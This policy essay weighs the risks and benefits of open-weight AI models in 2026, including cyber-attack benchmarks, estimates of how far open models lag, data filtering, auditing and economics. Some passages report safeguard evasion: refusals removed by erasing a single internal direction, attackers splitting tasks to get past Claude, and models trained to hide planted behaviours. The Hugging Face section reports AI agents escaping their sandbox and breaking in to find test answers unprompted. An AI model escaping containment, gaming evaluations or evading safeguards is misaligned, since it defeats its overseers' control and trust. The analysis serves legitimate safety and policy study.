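In July, open models were still far behind closed ones on the most severe kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code at all. In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in V8, part of the software that powers the Chrome browser. The leading closed models achieved the most severe kind on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar pattern.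 GLM-5.2 was comparable to closed models on contained technical problems but solved none of the challenges that required a long chain of dependent steps.

By October, an open model was producing working attacks on real software. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw by studying the fix. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at costs of roughly $1,000. Because the model worked from flaws that had already been found, it only had to produce an attack before users installed the update. Companies that take weeks to install updates are exposed for longer.

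The price of each attempt matters because an attacker can try again. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, one full attempt on its simulated network would cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The safeguards built into these models did little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but when CAISI asked it to develop attacks without stating a criminal purpose, it refused none of ten tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Misusing the models is at least as easy as these results suggest, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. A terrorism benchmark described in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at West Point, the US military academy, showed almost no guardrails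 on open models that users had altered in this way, and poor results for the other models too.

Under the marginal-risk test, the comparison between open and closed models now depends on safeguards. The best closed models are much better at hacking, but the figures above come from versions the public cannot access, with the outer layer of safeguards turned off. Open models are less capable but have no lasting safeguards.

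### How far behind open models are

A lag in months is easier to grasp than a difference in test scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the simplest calculation. It takes an open model's release date and subtracts the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score.

CAISI has to combine many tests into one score first. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ, the chance of success is

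P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from all the models' results, weights five subject areas equally, and reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

CAISI reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where the DeepSeek model had an even chance. CAISI estimated the lag by looking for when American models had been at DeepSeek's level, and the closest match was GPT-5, from about eight months earlier.

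Other estimates for 2026 range from two months to seven:

| Open model | Who estimated it | Lag | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, some of them private |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | About 2 months | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | Public and private benchmarks |
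| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks and simulated networks |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | One public index |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that pools 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, and the questions can end up in its training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 74% on a public set of programming problems, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private programming test, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus. The private results are probably the better guide to danger, because the model won't have practised on a real target either.

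Tests also stop distinguishing between models when scores get close to the maximum. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, almost the same as the 99.5% scored by Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. Old models that score near the bottom of a modern test are just as hard to rank. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore changes the tests for each generation and scores every model against the best model of its time.

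Open models can also be a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable, because the lag measures the time since closed models passed a certain level, not how much they have improved since. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Two months later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps. AISI warned that its lag figure of four to seven months could not predict how soon open models would make the same jumps.

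Estimates since the summer of how far open-weight models lag have varied. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla based it on the length of task that models can complete. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting that tighter access to chips and better defences against distillation might widen the gap to nine months, and that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the American open model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

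These numbers come from different tests, so they should not be read as a trend. AISI is one of the few to have used a similar method over time, and its estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared his estimate with the performance of Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did not test hacking, and Kimi K3 was well behind on the government hacking tests, so Amodei's estimate may have been about right.

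These lags all assume that the user can run the best open model. According to Mozilla's report, that model scores ten points higher on a general index than the best open model that fits on one server, and 23 points higher than the best that fits on a single graphics chip. A lone attacker who wants to avoid renting computers therefore has to wait considerably longer than these lags.

### Taking dangerous material out of training

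If users can remove refusals, a developer might do better to release a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models were no worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the missing material, the filtering held up more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training.

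This is one of the most encouraging results for open release, because the protection remains once users have the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The models were also very small by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of what the filter removed.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking on a model several hundred times as large. In October 2026, it announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the text and practice exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting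 software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

The filtering had a modest effect. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.5 points higher without the filtering, which reduced that gain by about a sixth, to 48 points. K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than K3, which had already completed AISI's simulated attack.

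Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. A model can be excellent at most things without knowing how to grow a pathogen, but finding a flaw in a program uses much the same skills as fixing one, so a developer who wants to sell a good programming model cannot filter those skills out. It is also unclear how much work it would take to train the missing skills back in.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. The account also weakens the claim that only competitors selling closed models worry about such dangers, because Moonshot's business depends on open release, yet it measured the danger of its own model and decided to keep the unfiltered version private. The Indian Express describes that choice as voluntary, so the public is relying on the company's judgement, and another developer could choose differently.

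### The case for tighter rules

Amodei opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants governments to require testing of both open and closed models. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and loses business to cheaper open ones, so it has a commercial interest in rules that slow open models down. The argument still deserves to be judged on its merits, and it is considerably stronger than it was in 2024.

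Supporters of pre-release testing argue that dangerous capabilities now reach open models within months of appearing in closed ones, but without the closed models' protections. Because release is permanent, they say, developers should look for danger beforehand. They add that a test costs little compared with training the model, and that if it finds nothing alarming, the developer publishes a few weeks later than planned and the public keeps nearly all the benefits of openness.

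Recent events support most of these steps. Developers released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not prevent the development of attacks. CAISI and AISI published their findings on Kimi K3 only four days before the planned release of its weights, and Moonshot had no obligation to wait for the findings or act on them. If the company had been less careful, K3.1 Pro might have been released with all of its hacking capabilities.

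Applying the same tests to open and closed models would affect open ones more, because a closed model that does badly can still be sold with filters and monitoring, while an open model has to be safe enough without them. A mandatory test with a pass mark would therefore sometimes stop an open release while allowing an equally capable closed one. That seems justified if the protections around the closed model work, but a strict pass mark could turn the policy into something close to the blanket ban that Amodei says he does not want. Requiring developers to test and publish the results, with no pass mark, would be much milder but would also do much less to prevent harm.

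One reply is that physical steps remain the bottleneck. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports the objection that biological and nuclear weapons face far higher practical barriers than attacks on software. The 2025 laboratory trial supports this for biology. The barrier is higher still for nuclear weapons, since advice cannot supply enriched uranium. This is a good reason not to restrict today's open models because of these weapons, though in biology it depends on a single trial with models that are now old. It does not answer the cyber argument, since a cyber attacker needs only a computer, and RedMonk accepts that the falling cost of malware is a real danger.

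Defenders also gain from open models, because they can use the same skills to find and repair flaws in their own systems, including old software that nobody else maintains. Bengio and colleagues did not think the evidence settled whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The answer probably depends on how quickly defenders can act. A large company that repairs flaws within hours may benefit more than its attackers, while a small hospital with an outdated network gains little from a tool it has no staff to run. The lag between closed and open models helps defenders, because they can use the best closed models for several months before attackers have an open equivalent, but this advantage shrinks as the lag gets shorter.

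Perhaps the most common reply is that few harms have been documented. Open models have been available for years without causing a catastrophe, and the best-known large attack run by AI used a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations (SFist, *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers*, 2025). The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

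The episode shows that being closed does not by itself make a model safe. But the public knows about it only because Anthropic could see the requests. The company mapped the operation over ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen the requests, and investigators might never have learned that AI was involved. One would therefore expect few known attacks with open models whether such attacks are rare or common. The low count is still weak evidence that they are rare, because a major disaster would be hard to miss.

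The evidence supports mandatory testing for cyber capabilities better than any restriction based on biological risks, and it supports a blanket restriction least. Most open models are far less capable than Kimi K3, so a rule covering every release would burden thousands of harmless models to catch a handful of dangerous ones.

### Harms from small models

The harm that open weights have most clearly made worse is the creation of sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, though the argument about advanced models can distract from it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. It is not known how many were made with open models, but open models suit this purpose for the reasons Kapoor and colleagues gave.

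Closed services cause this harm too. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children. Governments complained and xAI restricted the feature, which no developer could do for copies of an open model.

Rules based on size do not cover these models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022 that people still adapt, runs on an ordinary gaming computer. It has about one billion weights, which is a tenth of NTIA's minimum and less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's total. Programs that imitate a person's voice for fraud can be smaller still. Mandatory testing of the most capable models would cover none of these, and the lags calculated above do not apply to them, because they were already good enough to do the damage years ago.

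Language models mostly repeat or combine what people have already written, but specialised biological design tools can produce new biological information. For this reason, NTIA wanted capable design tools considered whatever their size. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

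## What outside inspection of model weights makes possible

Policy documents cite outside examination of the model more often than any other benefit of open weights except innovation. NTIA considered access to the weights necessary for most useful testing, and thought it helped neutral third parties check a developer's own safety work. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others made the same argument in an open letter in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. A ban on publishing weights would end much of this work on new models. How serious that loss would be depends on whether closed models could provide the same benefit. NTIA applied this comparison with closed models to risks as well as benefits.

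### What people do with the weights

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them through dozens of layers before it produces each word. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers, or change them and see how the output changes. Users of a closed service normally see only the output.

Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this access to study how models refuse requests. They gave 13 open-weight models harmful and harmless instructions and measured the average difference in internal activity between the two. When they erased that one pattern, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This finding helps explain why people can remove the safeguards on open models so cheaply, but it also gives them a method for doing so. NTIA had warned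 that experiments on open weights can also show attackers new ways to exploit closed models, because the two can share properties.

Open weights also let researchers repeat a test on an unchanged model, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it at any time. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions about prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Once a company retires a hosted version, outside researchers can no longer rerun tests on it.

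For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have known hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine each one 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they built the test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published them, so anyone can check the results.

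Auditors can test an open model without the developer's consent. CAISI needed only a copy of GLM-5.2's weights to find that the model refused none of ten attack-development tasks, a result unfavorable to its developer, Z.ai. By contrast, CAISI tests the leading American closed models under voluntary agreements, which a company could decline to renew.

In *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models for Structured Medical Information Retrieval*, Wiest, Ferber, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a local copy of Llama 2 to search 500 patient histories for signs of advanced liver disease, which kept the records in-house. They compared its answers with those of three medical experts. The largest version identified every case of cirrhosis and correctly ruled it out in 96% of the patients without it, but identified only 76% of cases of confusion, another sign of the disease. A hospital can also sign a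 confidentiality agreement with a closed provider, so the privacy advantage of a local model is one of degree.

NTIA's main example for cyber defence was weak, though a much better one came two years later. It cited Security-BERT, an attack-detection tool that protects private data, as a fine-tuned version of an open model. But BERT, the Google model it builds on, dates from 2018 and has at most about 340 million weights, far below the 10 billion minimum for NTIA's review, so a restriction on advanced models would not have affected it.

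### The Hugging Face incident

On 11 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share more than 3 million models. OpenAI (2026) later established that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that controlled their network access and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to look for them, without direction from any OpenAI employee.

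Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes the response. An alert system that uses language models to sort security signals flagged the break-in. Staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done, and they first tried leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. One of these models was Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

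Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. None of the credentials in the log left the company. OpenAI likewise says that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, both wrote that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to detect the attack. But the company's own disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the analysis, and does not name the model that raised the alert.

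The incident is good evidence for two of the benefits above: using a model without the developer's permission and keeping sensitive data in-house. It provides little evidence about inspection in the strict sense, since nobody had to examine GLM-5.2's weights to use it. It also does not show that open models are better at defence, because the obstacle was the providers' rules, which a provider could have relaxed for a customer it trusted. OpenAI had a scheme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack.

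GLM-5.2 was useful because it would process attack commands, which would also make it useful to a criminal. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, acknowledged in a talk in Helsinki that the properties that help defenders can also help attackers.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models had let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought the case showed that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Loosening those limits would help defenders without anyone publishing weights, but it would also help attackers. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and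 advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it used the incident to its advantage. Delangue led a march in San Francisco and the company lobbied lawmakers in Washington, according to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*. By September, Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the broader claims, but Hugging Face is not the only source for the basic facts. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, because closed models in their developer's own laboratory carried it out.

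### What inspection can miss

Researchers can have a model's weights and still not understand the model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often an investigator could find a behaviour deliberately trained into a model. Each of their 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from thousands of example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

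The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answers for it, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
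| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

Even the best of these tools missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts. The tools that read or alter internal activity, which are the ones that need the weights, did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on the models trained on example conversations.

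That complicates the case for publishing weights, because a developer could offer the most successful tools through an API. Writing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue doesn't require access to the weights. However, the developer would have to agree to offer this, while anyone with the weights can do it without permission.

The results may understate what real audits could find, since a stronger model or a team of specialists would probably find more. But the test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the investigator knew there was a planted behaviour to find.

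Anyone with the training data could have seen what the model had been taught by reading a few of the 40,000 documents. Outsiders who lack the data can only look for indirect signs that it contained planted material or the answers to public tests. NTIA accepted that weights alone are "insufficient" for more exhaustive testing.

Inspecting a large model also takes a lot of computing power. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* compared the 350,000 advanced chips that Meta expected to own by the end of 2024 with the hundreds available at leading universities. Anyone may examine Kimi K3, but it is too large for most university laboratories to run.

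Finding a flaw does not remove it from copies people have already downloaded, though NTIA expected developers to use outsiders' findings to improve later models. OpenAI had more control over its prototype, which it deactivated and encrypted after the attack on Hugging Face. It also restricted researchers' access to the model. But outsiders could not examine it independently and had to rely on what OpenAI published and on an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that worked with the company.

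### Giving access to vetted researchers instead

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler, Moulange and colleagues made an influential case for a middle course. They agreed that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, but they expected that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models would soon outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not publish those models, at least at first, and could preserve many of the benefits in other ways, such as by giving researchers and auditors structured access.

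A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers run code there that records or alters the model's internal activity. This would probably work well for research on that activity, because few people have the skills for it and the number needing access would be manageable. The developer could also promise to keep a version unchanged for several years so that others could repeat the tests.

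Structured access would be less useful to a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines, unless the developer gave it the weights. Each additional copy makes a leak more likely. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

Critics of structured access mostly ask who gets vetted and who decides. A developer that chooses its own inspectors can turn away the people most likely to embarrass it. Even when everyone acts in good faith, vetting tends to happen late. Many developers rely on Hugging Face, which made it an obvious candidate for trusted access to security tools, but it was not enrolled when it needed them. A small company or an independent researcher abroad would presumably wait longer.

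A public body could instead decide who gets to inspect a model's weights. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators already decide which researchers qualify for access to data held by the largest social media platforms. A similar rule for AI could require developers to give access to anyone the regulator approved. This would prevent developers from choosing friendly inspectors, but the regulator might have its own biases, for example against foreign researchers. It would also need enough expert staff to process applications quickly.

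The case for publication is weaker still where researchers can use models that are already public. *AuditBench* appeared in February 2026 but relied mainly on a Llama model from December 2024, so blocking a future release would not have affected it. By NTIA's test, inspection should therefore count in favour of a new release only if researchers could learn something from that model that they could not learn from older ones, as they sometimes could. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models not to confess, because many readily did so when asked, and a more capable model might hide its behaviour without such training.

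Inspection is thus a strong reason not to ban open weights as a class, since a ban would hamper research on many harmless models and no government has a vetting scheme ready to replace open access. It is a much weaker reason against delaying the release of one unusually dangerous model for a few months while vetted researchers examine it.

### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software, which NTIA says has added trillions of dollars to the global economy. The comparison works fairly well for innovation, because people can build on a published model much as they build on published code, though the model's developer gets less back. NTIA observed that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and usage records that closed developers collect, and that heavy customisation splits users among many versions.

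The comparison is weaker for security. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door hidden in xz, a widely used compression tool. After he published his findings, other programmers could study the code and confirm what it did, and Linux distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions.

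Every stage of this is harder with a model. No one can find a back door by reading billions of weights, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that indirect methods often fail. Removing an unwanted behaviour usually requires further training, which can also change other behaviours.

Whether people then install the corrected version depends on whom the flaw harms. Most flaws in ordinary software endanger the person running it, who has good reason to update. The same is true of some flaws in models, such as wrong medical answers or a tendency to write insecure code. But someone who wants help with an attack has good reason to keep the version that provides it, even after researchers report the problem.

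## Competition, cost and national independence

Vetted access could give researchers much of what they want from open weights, but it would do little for a start-up that wants a cheap model it can alter, or for a government that wants a model no foreign supplier can withdraw. American officials have relied heavily on these economic and strategic arguments since 2024. Events in 2026 made both concerns more pressing, though they also suggested that China may be gaining more from openness than the United States.

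### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the Trump White House argued in *America's AI Action Plan* that start-ups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed-model provider, that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to such a provider, and that academic research often needs access to weights and training data.

The White House also claimed that open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. Foreign companies that build software around American models will tend to hire people who know those models and buy other products that work with them. The weights also carry the developer's choices about what a model should refuse or how it should describe a disputed border. The White House wanted the leading open models to be "founded on American values", and the United States would lose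 that influence if it banned their release.

The claim about start-ups is sound but somewhat overstated. A start-up that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does, but it still needs someone to publish newer models.

The White House's Action Plan described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". Unlike NTIA's review, it did not call for thresholds at which the government would reconsider that position. It also did not explain how a bad result in CAISI's evaluations would affect a developer who wanted to publish the weights.

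Most of the measures the White House promised concerned computing power. Federal agencies would help develop a financial market for it, so that academics and start-ups could buy what they needed without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies. They would also expand a pilot programme that gives researchers computing, data and models from private companies, and publish a new plan for federal AI research. NTIA would bring companies and other interested groups together to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

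These measures were modest support for an aim as large as setting global standards, and none of them paid anyone to train a leading open model. Some members of the administration also worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

### The argument from competition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, had backed open weights a year earlier for reasons largely unrelated to China. Its staff published a statement on open-weight models on 10 July 2024. Two weeks later its chair, Lina Khan, told start-up founders that such models could "liberate startups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024).

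A start-up that builds its product on a closed model has a single supplier, which can raise the price, change the terms or launch a rival product. When the weights are public, any hosting company with enough chips can offer the same model. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and a customer who dislikes one host can move to another without rebuilding the product.

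In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, Khan described these benefits as possible under the right conditions, and stressed that building such models takes a great deal of money and other resources. NTIA was more doubtful. It thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because few organisations had the computing power to compete in it.

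NTIA was right that few developers could train such models, but it seems to have underestimated how much competitive pressure those few could create by publishing them. Two years later, Chinese developers were giving away models nearly as good as the best American ones, and large American companies were using them.

The competition argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay. Buyers want models near the frontier, so open models would gradually put less pressure on prices if no new ones could be released. Delaying one dangerous release by a few months would do much less harm to competition. The FTC's involvement also suggested enforcing existing law as an alternative to new restrictions. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, urged the agency to police open-weight AI with its powers over unfair and deceptive practices. It preferred this approach to a California bill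 that it said would license such models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order, an export-control directive that cited national security, covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, to ensure compliance. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

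The company later said that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign customers did not immediately regain full access. Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 gradually and had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

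The order came days before leaders of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, met in France. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned off access like a light switch, and promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

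Before June, foreign officials could treat losing access to an American model as a remote possibility. Then Fable 5 became unavailable without notice. A tax office that had built a helpline on it would have lost the service that evening, while one running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected. This gave even allied governments a practical reason to want open models available.

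It is harder to show that governments acted on that reason. They first asked for the closed models back. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the blocked models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Such a scheme might make another interruption less likely, but the US government would still decide who counted as trusted.

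Some countries had turned to open weights before the order. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly paid for by a government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Open weights let a country have a national model without paying to train one from scratch, although that model still starts from another country's work.

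Open weights make a government only partly independent of foreign suppliers. Keeping a model's weights on its own servers protects a government from losing that model, but not from losing access to the next one or to the chips to run it. The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so a government that refuses to depend on a foreign service accepts a weaker model. Other governments can also restrict the chips it needs. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

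### The House committees' investigation

The same wish for cheap, adaptable models has led American companies to Chinese ones. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating this by writing to Airbnb, the rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They later added DoorDash, the food delivery company, to the investigation. According to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the two committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

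Over seven months the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies. They received classified briefings, held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, and consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives. They published their findings on 20 November, with a classified annex.

This method can show in some detail why particular companies chose Chinese models, but not how common the practice is, because the committees picked the companies rather than surveying a representative sample. The developers they consulted may also have included companies that lose business to open models.

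Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three cases:

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure. An assistant built on them handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.
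- **DoorDash** had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs.

Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese weights without paying a Chinese developer. They cited performance, cost, speed and flexibility as their reasons for choosing a model. The White House and the FTC had predicted similar benefits, but American companies were getting them from Chinese models.

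When the Action Plan came out, Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* observed that most of this activity was at start-ups using Qwen, and that larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models. The cases of Airbnb and DoorDash, both large companies, show how quickly habits changed. However, Airbnb told the broadcaster CNBC that its AI runs mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is limited (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

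### What the usage and price figures count

The best-known usage figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), an article about the House findings, reports that in August 2026 about 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

Similar published percentages measure different things. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a July figure for Chinese models alone, while Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* gives one for traffic from all countries. The House committees also used download figures.

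| Reported by | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Uren | Open-weight models' share of US token requests on OpenRouter, August 2026 | 60% |
| eWeek | Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 60% |
| Rogin and Frankel | Chinese models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter | Close to 60% |
| Bot Mutiny, from the House report | Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading site for open models, over about a year | 41% |

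None of these figures is a share of all American AI use. OpenRouter's data exclude companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, so the committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the data also exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would overstate the Chinese share. OpenRouter's customers chose a service for comparing and switching between models, so they probably care more about price than most. Download counts are no better a measure of use, because a single copy may serve millions of people or never run at all.

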